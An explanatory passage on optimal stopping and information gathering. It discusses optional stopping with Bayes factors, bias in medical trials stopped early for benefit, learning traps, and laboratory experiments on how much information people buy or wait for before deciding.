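A low threshold also allows many errors. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes simulations by Kruschke that used up to 1,500 tosses of a fair coin. Stopping on a *Bayes factor*, a likelihood ratio averaged over a prior, falsely rejected the coin's fairness in just over 20% of sequences. By the gambler's argument, the threshold must have been below 5 to produce this rate. Stopping on p-values instead pushed the rate towards 100%.

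According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a method that gives protection at every possible stopping point is in practice less likely to detect a real effect than the best test for a sample size fixed in advance.

### When the prior or the model is wrong

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended optional stopping with 40,000 simulated experiments. Half had no effect, and the other half had effects drawn at random from the prior. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the two hypotheses were true in about that ratio.

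De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept this result but question how much it shows in practice. Researchers often choose a standard prior for convenience, not because they believe real effects follow it. The odds may then be wrong for the effects the researchers actually study, even though they are right on average over effects drawn from the prior. Some standard priors also depend on the planned sample size. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that the odds keep their meaning under any stopping rule, but only if the prior doesn't depend on when the experiment stops.

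An incorrect model can do more damage. Suppose an agent in the guessing problem believes that its signals are right 70% of the time, but they are really coin tosses. It will eventually reach a lead of three for one state or the other, and will then be 92.7% confident but right only half the time. By the Bayesian argument, the stopping rule adds nothing to this error, but the agent still needs a separate check on the accuracy of its signals.

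### Medical trials that stop early

Doctors sometimes end a trial early because the results so far strongly favour the new treatment. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 such trials with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and did not stop early. For each trial they calculated the *relative risk*, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it.

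The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the completed trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If completed trials showed that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, stopped trials would typically show a cut of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together found no statistically significant benefit. The largest gaps occurred when the stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the size of the gap once Bassler and colleagues took the number of events into account.

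Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, objected to the comparison itself because a trial's own results determined which group it joined. They said this was like moving the patients who did well into the treatment group after the trial and then announcing that the treatment worked.

The guessing problem shows how strong this objection is. When agents stop after three signals, on average 93% of the signals in their samples are right, compared with 68% for agents who need more. The groups differ this much even though every signal had the same accuracy and the pooled figure was exactly right.

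Goodman and colleagues added that bias is a property of a procedure, so a subset of results cannot be called biased. In their view, leaving out the stopped trials would create the bias that Bassler and colleagues feared. Korn and colleagues questioned one of the matches. A stopped trial of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab studied patients after surgery, but two of the three completed trials used for comparison studied patients whose cancer had spread. The third found a benefit as large as the stopped trial's.

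In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori noted that all the critics accepted that stopped trials overestimate benefits on average. Comparing stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, still gave a ratio of 0.85. This comparison helps a doctor who has read only a stopped trial judge how far to trust the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that an average of all the trials would be wrong.

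Later work has mostly supported the critics about averages. *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping* (Schou and Marschner, 2013) found that including stopped trials gives an essentially unbiased average, and that excluding them makes treatments look less effective than they are. In *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)*, Walter, Guyatt, Bassler and colleagues (2019) calculated that the overall bias from a stopping rule is usually less than 10% of the true benefit, but warned that trials that do stop early can be quite misleading, especially if stopping was unlikely.

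Law, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure*, give a simple example of why a weighted average of all the trials comes out right. Trials of a useless treatment stop halfway if the estimated benefit is positive. The full-length trials underestimate the benefit by half as much, on average, as the stopped trials overestimate it, because the second half of their data is unbiased. They also have twice as many patients, so the errors cancel in an average weighted by trial size. The influential GRADE guidelines nevertheless advise reviewers to repeat their analysis without the trials that stopped early for benefit, and to trust that result more if the two disagree.

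### Deciding and measuring in medicine

In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials with known treatment effects. They assumed that half the treatments did nothing and 5% were harmful. After one interim look, 4.7% of the trials stopped early. The median risk reduction in these trials appeared to be 55%, but the true median was 39%. Yet fewer than 1% of the treatments in the stopped trials were harmful.

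An early stop was therefore much better evidence that a treatment wasn't harmful than of how well it worked. That may be enough to choose between a cheap drug and nothing. But suppose a drug has side effects that are worth accepting only if it cuts the risk by at least 45%. A doctor who relied on the apparent reduction of 55% would mistakenly prescribe it, because the true reduction was 39%. Stopping early also leaves less time for side effects to appear.

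Some of the exaggeration occurs even without early stopping. When Liu and Garrison ran the same kind of trial to its planned end, those with a significant result overestimated the reduction by a median of 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for the stopped trials. The number of events mattered most. Whether or not a trial stopped early, it needed about 250 events to keep the typical overestimate below 5 points. That figure depends on their assumptions, and they expect trials of treatments that are less likely to work to need more events.

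By contrast, *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* notes that trials stopped because a treatment looks unpromising can substantially underestimate its benefit.

Readers therefore need to know why a trial ended, and the reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks researchers to state the reason. It warns particularly against unplanned looks at the data after very few events, when the results are likely to be extreme by chance. Ellenberg and colleagues recommend adjusting the estimate with existing statistical methods. They see serious ethical problems in withholding a life-saving treatment from half the patients just to measure its benefit more precisely.

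Averaging works only if researchers run and publish the other trials. An impressive early result can discourage them from doing so, which *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* calls a "freezing" effect. The exaggerated estimate then remains because nobody collects the data that would correct it.

### Settling on the worse option

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that even an agent who experiments optimally can settle forever on the worse of two options. His example was a shop that tries two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. The shop learns about a price only by charging it. After a run of bad luck with the better price, the shop's best strategy may be to abandon that price, and it will then never learn that the price was better.

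In one example, a firm has a familiar method that succeeds half the time. A new method's success rate is either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. The firm uses one method in each period and receives 1 for a success. It values a payoff at 90% of the same payoff one period earlier.

The new method is worth trying first because it has the same expected payoff as the familiar one and also provides information. Each success multiplies the odds that it is the better method by four, and each failure divides them by four. After one failure, the new method has a 1 in 5 chance of being better. If the firm continues until failures outnumber successes by two, its total expected payoff is 0.11 higher than if it switches immediately. After two failures, the chance that the new method is better is only 1 in 17, and trying it again would lower the firm's expected payoff by 0.28. The firm should switch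 to the familiar method once failures outnumber successes by two.

If the new method is better, there is still a (0.2/0.8)², or 1/16, chance that failures will lead by two at some point and the firm will abandon it. Using the familiar method gives the firm no information about the new one, so its belief never changes again. A more patient firm experiments for longer. If it values each period's payoff at 99% of the previous one's, it should wait until failures lead by three, which reduces the chance of abandoning a better method to 1/64. As long as the firm discounts the future at all, some chance of this error remains.

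A wrong cascade can last for a similar reason, but a firm can make this mistake without anyone to copy.

### Learning traps

People can also settle on a poor source of information. Annie Liang and Xiaosheng Mu modeled a series of people who each choose the source that most improves their own prediction, then pass on what they have learned. Liang and Mu showed that the group can get stuck with inferior sources forever, which they called a *learning trap*.

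Suppose people want to weigh an object and have two scales. The rough scale has a typical error of 4 grams. The precise scale has a typical error of 1 gram, but all its readings are off by the same unknown amount, typically 10 grams. Someone could measure this offset by reading the precise scale when it is empty. Each person takes one reading and records it for those who follow.

The first person gets a better estimate from the rough scale. Reading the precise scale empty would be pointless for them, since that reading alone gives no information about the object. Everyone after them faces the same choice. After 100 readings on the rough scale, the typical error of their average is 0.4 grams. If they had instead used the precise scale 50 times with the object and 50 times empty, the typical error would be 0.2 grams.

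The group still approaches the true weight, but it uses four times as many readings as necessary to reach any given accuracy. As with the pairs of medical tests that are worthless separately, the problem is that each person considers only one reading. Anyone who could take two would weigh the object on the precise scale and then read that scale empty. Having both readings on record would also make the precise scale the better choice for the next person.

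An agent who plans ahead can avoid such a trap, but an early distraction may still have lasting effects. Liang and colleagues show that when there are two sources, diverting an agent's attention to one of them once can increase the total attention that source has received at every later date. With more than two sources, the result depends on how the unknown quantities are related. The agent in their model still eventually uses all the sources.

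### Right in advance and wrong in the end

A decision to stop can be right when the agent makes it and still lead to a mistake, because the agent has to choose a rule before it knows which cases will go wrong. In the guessing problem, about seven in every hundred agents who stop at a lead of three guess wrong. Waiting for a lead of four would prevent about four of these errors, but the extra signals would cost more than the better guesses were worth. More signals would be worth buying for the seven who are about to guess wrong, but nobody can identify them because all hundred have the same posterior.

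One wrong guess therefore doesn't show that the agent stopped too soon, just as a loss didn't show that the executive who pulled out of a project had been wrong to invest. Repeated errors are better evidence. If 30 of the hundred agents guessed wrong instead of seven, their signals were probably less accurate than they believed, and they should reconsider where to stop.

A firm that gives up a better method is in the same position as an agent that guesses wrong, except that the firm may never find out. Of the firms that switch once failures outnumber successes by two, 1 in 17 has abandoned the better method. To identify those firms, all of them would have to resume an experiment they expect to lose money on.

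## How closely people follow the optimal stopping point

Outsiders can rarely prove that someone stopped at the wrong time if they don't know what information that person had. But in a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs, the prices and the accuracy of the signals, so they can calculate the best stopping point and then watch the same person stop many times.

### Too many expensive signals and too few cheap ones

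In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page gave 162 students in Australia a version of the guessing problem with 60% signals. A computer randomly chose one of two urns, one with six white balls and four black, the other with four white and six black. Every two seconds it drew a ball from the chosen urn and put it back, and each ball cost the student $0.10, $0.50 or $1, depending on the group. Students could stop at any time and guess the urn, earning $20 if right and nothing if wrong. Each played 80 rounds, one of which counted for payment.

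| Price of a ball | Best lead at which to stop | Average lead when students stopped | Average number of balls under the best rule | Average number students saw | Average payoff under the best rule | Students' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 5 | 2.9 | 19.1 | 9.4 | $15.65 | $13.61 |
| $0.50 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.6 | $11.42 | $10.15 |
| $1.00 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 4.2 | $10.47 | $7.96 |

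Students saw half the optimal number of balls when balls were cheap and four times the optimal number when they were expensive. They responded too weakly to the price. Raising it tenfold cut the number of balls they saw by a little more than half, when it should have cut it by 95%. At $1 a ball, students would have done better to guess without seeing any, which earns $10 on average.

The shortfall at ten cents may be larger than the table shows. The formulas for the guessing problem give a best lead of six at that price, which is worth about 12 cents more per round than a lead of five.

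The students did not follow the one-step rule, under which they would have stopped after one ball at every price. Risk aversion doesn't explain the pattern either, since the three groups were about equally risk-averse.

Students may have bought too few cheap balls because they didn't want to wait to see more, and the calculation leaves out waiting time. Seeing ten more balls in each of 80 rounds would have taken about 26 minutes and, because only one round counted, raised a student's expected earnings by only about $2 in total. A bored student might reasonably have refused. An experimenter could test this explanation by showing the balls instantly. If students still stopped too early, impatience would not be the reason.

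Impatience can't explain why students bought too many balls at $1, since the extra balls lost them both time and money. Students in the two more expensive groups bought fewer unnecessary balls with practice, which suggests that part of the excess was a mistake. Those who paid ten cents did not improve. This may be because people can see overspending after every round, whereas someone who stops too early sees only an occasional wrong guess, which could have happened anyway.

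### How random errors can cause both problems

In the 2021 version of their study, Descamps and colleagues show that *Fechner errors* can produce both departures. These are random errors in comparing the values of two options, here stopping and continuing, and they are more common when the values are close.

Random errors can lower the average number of balls people see when each ball costs ten cents and raise it when each costs $1. Suppose everyone sees one ball and then makes the wrong choice between stopping and continuing 10% of the time. At ten cents, a person should usually continue for a long time, but a single mistaken stop ends the search. The average falls from 19 balls to about eight. At $1, the person should stop after the first ball, so an error can only lengthen the search. The average rises from 1 to about 1.2.

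This fixed error rate gives close to the number of cheap balls that students saw, but far fewer than the 4.2 expensive balls they saw. Students must have made errors much more often when balls were expensive. That is possible in a Fechner model, because buying one unnecessary ball loses at most $1 when the prize is $20.

In a 2019 draft, Descamps and colleagues had favoured a different explanation, confirmation bias. They estimated that students counted a ball that agreed with their current view as almost two balls. This bias makes a person confident too quickly. Early on, the person expects one more ball to add a lot of confidence, and so buys it even for $1. A few balls later, the person feels almost certain and stops even if another ball costs only ten cents. When the model included this bias, about three quarters of the students' decisions came within one ball of the best number given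 their distorted beliefs.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations, bias and random error, by asking for a probability after every ball and showing each person the same sequence twice. Biased people would report too much confidence and stop at the same point both times. People who make random errors would report roughly correct probabilities but often stop at different points.

### Paying for information that cannot change the choice

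In the urn experiment, the balls were informative about the right guess, but Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, offered 97 students at New York University information that could not improve their choice. Each student had to say which of two boxes, A or B, contained $20. A computer chose one of two urns with equal probability, drew a ball from it, and put the money in the box marked on the ball. In one version, all the balls in the first urn and 60% of those in the second were marked A. Box A was therefore the better choice whichever urn the computer had used, so choosing A at once strictly dominates paying to learn the urn and then choosing A.

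Even so, 18 of 23 students (78%) agreed to pay $0.50 to learn which urn it was before choosing. 43% agreed to pay $2, and 35% agreed to pay $4. All 23 students chose box A in the round that counted.

The students may not have thought through what they would do with the answer, so Eliaz and Schotter asked 21 others to say first which box they would choose for each urn. Eleven (52%) still agreed to pay $0.50. The difference from 78% could be due to chance, but a real effect could easily go unnoticed in groups this small.

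Another 21 students could pay to learn the urn only after choosing a box, and just one agreed to pay $0.50. Curiosity should have been as strong after the choice as before, so Eliaz and Schotter concluded that people want to feel confident at the moment they choose. One student described buying "a sense of security, no matter how false or unnecessary".

Their model adds a term for confidence to the expected payoff. If a person's chance of winning when choosing is θ, the choice is worth θ + v(θ), where v rises more and more steeply as θ approaches 1. Suppose v(θ) = θ². Without the information, θ is 0.8 and the choice is worth 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. With it, θ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.6, so the choice is worth 0.8 + (1 + 0.36)/2 = 1.48 on average. If winning $20 counts as 1, the extra 0.04 is worth 80 cents, so this person would pay $0.50 for the information but not $2.

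In the model, the information is worth more when the urns differ more, and the students' behaviour fits this. When 51% of the balls in the second urn were marked A, the share of students who would pay $0.50 rose from 48% when 60% of the balls in the first urn were marked A to 74% when all of them were.

If confidence is worth 80 cents to someone, paying 50 cents for it isn't a mistake, but the standard calculation leaves out that benefit. Eliaz and Schotter found that students kept buying the information when they faced the same choice repeatedly, which supports the view that they were paying for confidence. Stronger evidence would come from explaining to people why the information can't help and offering them a refund before they see it. Those who had misunderstood would take the refund, but those who wanted reassurance would not. The same test would help interpret the cascade experiments,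 in which people also bought signals they didn't need.

### Waiting for a fact and then acting on it

Information that should not affect a choice can still change it. Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, asked students to imagine registering for an interesting course. Of 140 students who read that a less popular professor would teach it, 82% said they would register. Another 149 read that they would find out the next day whether the course would have this professor or an excellent one. Since more than 80% of students would apparently have registered in either case, fewer than 20% had a reason to wait, but 56% chose to wait. Almost half of those who waited declined the course when they learned that the less popular professor would teach it, and only 71% of the whole group registered.

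The effect can also work in favour of an option. Only 29% of students would approve a mortgage for an applicant with an unpaid debt of $5,000. When the debt could have been $5,000 or $25,000, three quarters of students waited to find out. Most of them approved the loan after learning that it was $5,000, which brought total approval to 56%. A Princeton University article describes a similar result from Shafir's later work with dialysis nurses. Sixty-five percent were willing to donate a kidney to a relative if they had first chosen to be tested for compatibility, compared with 44% if they knew from the start that they were compatible.

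These choices were hypothetical, but Bastardi and Shafir also ran two experiments with real stakes. In one, 133 students received offers to split $10 and could veto them, which left both sides with nothing. Of those who saw at once that their offer was $2, 20% vetoed it. Others knew only that the offer would be $2 or $5, and could either give up their veto immediately or wait to see the offer for free. In this group, 43% waited, and 35% of the whole group vetoed the $2. The extra vetoes cost the group an average of 30 cents per person. In the other experiment, with only 45 students, 57% entered a raffle for a tape player when they knew the winner would have to pay $30. When the price could have been $10 or $30, and turned out to be $30, only 23% entered.

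Bastardi and Shafir's explanation is that people who wait for a fact come to see it as a reason for their choice. A student who has waited to hear who will teach the course naturally treats the less popular professor as a reason not to register.

Students may instead have taken the mention of an uncertain fact as a hint that it mattered. A scenario about buying a CD player during a sale tested this. Of the students who knew from the start that they also had to pay $90 to repair their amplifier, 91% would buy the player. When students read that the repair bill was uncertain, and then that it was $90, without choosing to wait, 75% would buy it. When they could choose to wait for the news, only 55% would. A hint might therefore explain the drop from 91% to 75%, but not the further drop to 55%.

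The reason for waiting also affected whether students bought the player. In another version, they could postpone the decision because the shops had already closed. About 70% did, as before, but 74% of those who postponed then bought the player, compared with 42% of those who had waited to learn the repair cost.

Waiting may have a benefit that the scenarios leave out. A loan officer who checks the size of a debt can more easily defend the decision if the loan goes wrong. But this explains only why people wait, because someone who waited just to avoid blame would then make the same decision as if they had known the fact all along.

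### Why a few draws can seem like enough

People often stop early when gathering more information would take only time. In *Explaining human sampling rates across different decision domains* (2022), van de Wouw, McKay and colleagues note that people commonly sample too little in experiments on optimal stopping.

Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, tested 265 students in Michigan. In one group, 88 students chose between pairs of buttons that paid out at unknown odds. They could make as many unpaid draws from both buttons as they liked before choosing one for a final draw that counted. Each draw took about a second, but the median student made only 12, six from each button.

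Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that small samples make choices feel easier because they exaggerate the differences between options. Suppose one button always pays 3, and the other pays 32 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. A person who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32. They would then be comparing an average of 3 with an average of 0, and the safe button would seem obviously better, even though the risky button earns more on average.

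The students' ratings fit this account. On a scale from 1 (extremely easy) to 6 (extremely difficult), the median difficulty rating was 2 among those who had made 12 draws or fewer and 3 among those who had made more. This could be because people draw more when a choice is hard. But another group of students, who only read summaries of these samples, also found the choice easier when the summary came from a small sample. The exaggerated differences therefore seem to make choosing easier. It is less certain that this ease makes people stop, because the experiment did not vary it while people were still drawing.

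Stopping after a few draws may also have been sensible. In simulations with 1,000 pairs of randomly generated gambles, Hertwig and Pleskac found that the gamble with the higher sample average was the better one about 60% of the time after one draw from each, and 81% after seven. Going from 10 draws to 20 added only 2 percentage points. The students also had little to gain, because each point was worth one cent and choosing the better button in the example above would have earned them an extra fifth of a cent on average.

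If people stop early because little is at stake, they should draw more when the stakes rise. Hertwig and Pleskac cite two earlier studies that suggest they do. The median number of draws was 11 in one and 33 in the other, where the payoffs were ten times larger. If small samples were due only to limited memory, larger payoffs should not have made so much difference.

### Expecting to use more information than one does

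People may also misjudge in advance how much information they will use. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports seven studies in which people expected themselves and others to weigh more evidence than they actually did when judging such things as peers, possible spouses and political candidates. According to the paper, people therefore overvalue long trial periods and overpay for decision aids.

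Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* and confirmed the results of 14, including one from Klein and O'Brien. Across all 26, the effects averaged 45% of their original size, so the gap between how much information people expect to use and how much they actually use may be smaller than it first appeared.

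This finding concerns predictions and doesn't show that people make up their minds too soon. O'Brien says in Chicago Booth's *Why people make up their minds sooner than they realize* that a little information is sometimes enough for an accurate judgement, but that it is hard to know in advance when.

The prediction matters most when people have to pay in advance. Suppose someone in the original guessing problem buys ten 70% signals at 0.02 each, but makes up their mind as soon as one state leads by three. On average they will use 5.7 of the signals and spend 0.086 on the ones they ignore. Buying signals one at a time would avoid this. Someone who knowingly pays for a long trial in case the decision turns out to be hard is not making this mistake. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking people beforehand how much of the trial they expect to use, then recording how much they do use.

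### Signs of stopping too late or too early

Before paying for more information, a person can make a provisional choice and then ask whether the information still seems worth the price. Almost nobody in Eliaz and Schotter's experiment paid once they had chosen. If the information no longer seems worth buying, the person probably wanted it mainly for reassurance. But a provisional choice can make even useful evidence seem unnecessary, so this check works only if the person has also considered which results would reverse the choice.

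A person who has waited for a fact can ask what they would have chosen if they had known it from the start. If that differs from their current choice, waiting may have led them to give the fact too much weight.

A choice that seems easy after a few quick observations can be a sign of stopping too early, especially if a rare outcome would matter. It takes 22 draws to have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Not seeing it in fewer draws is weak evidence that it can't happen.

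It also helps to imagine that the price of information were ten times higher or lower. Someone who would stop at about the same point at either price is probably giving too little weight to the price, as the students in the urn experiment did.

Those students did not learn from experience to buy more balls when they were cheap, but a record of their errors could have helped. A person who stops at a lead of three when each signal is 60% accurate guesses wrong 23% of the time. Waiting for a lead of six would reduce this to 8%. At ten cents a ball, the extra balls would cost about $1.70 per round, and the extra accuracy would be worth about $2.96.
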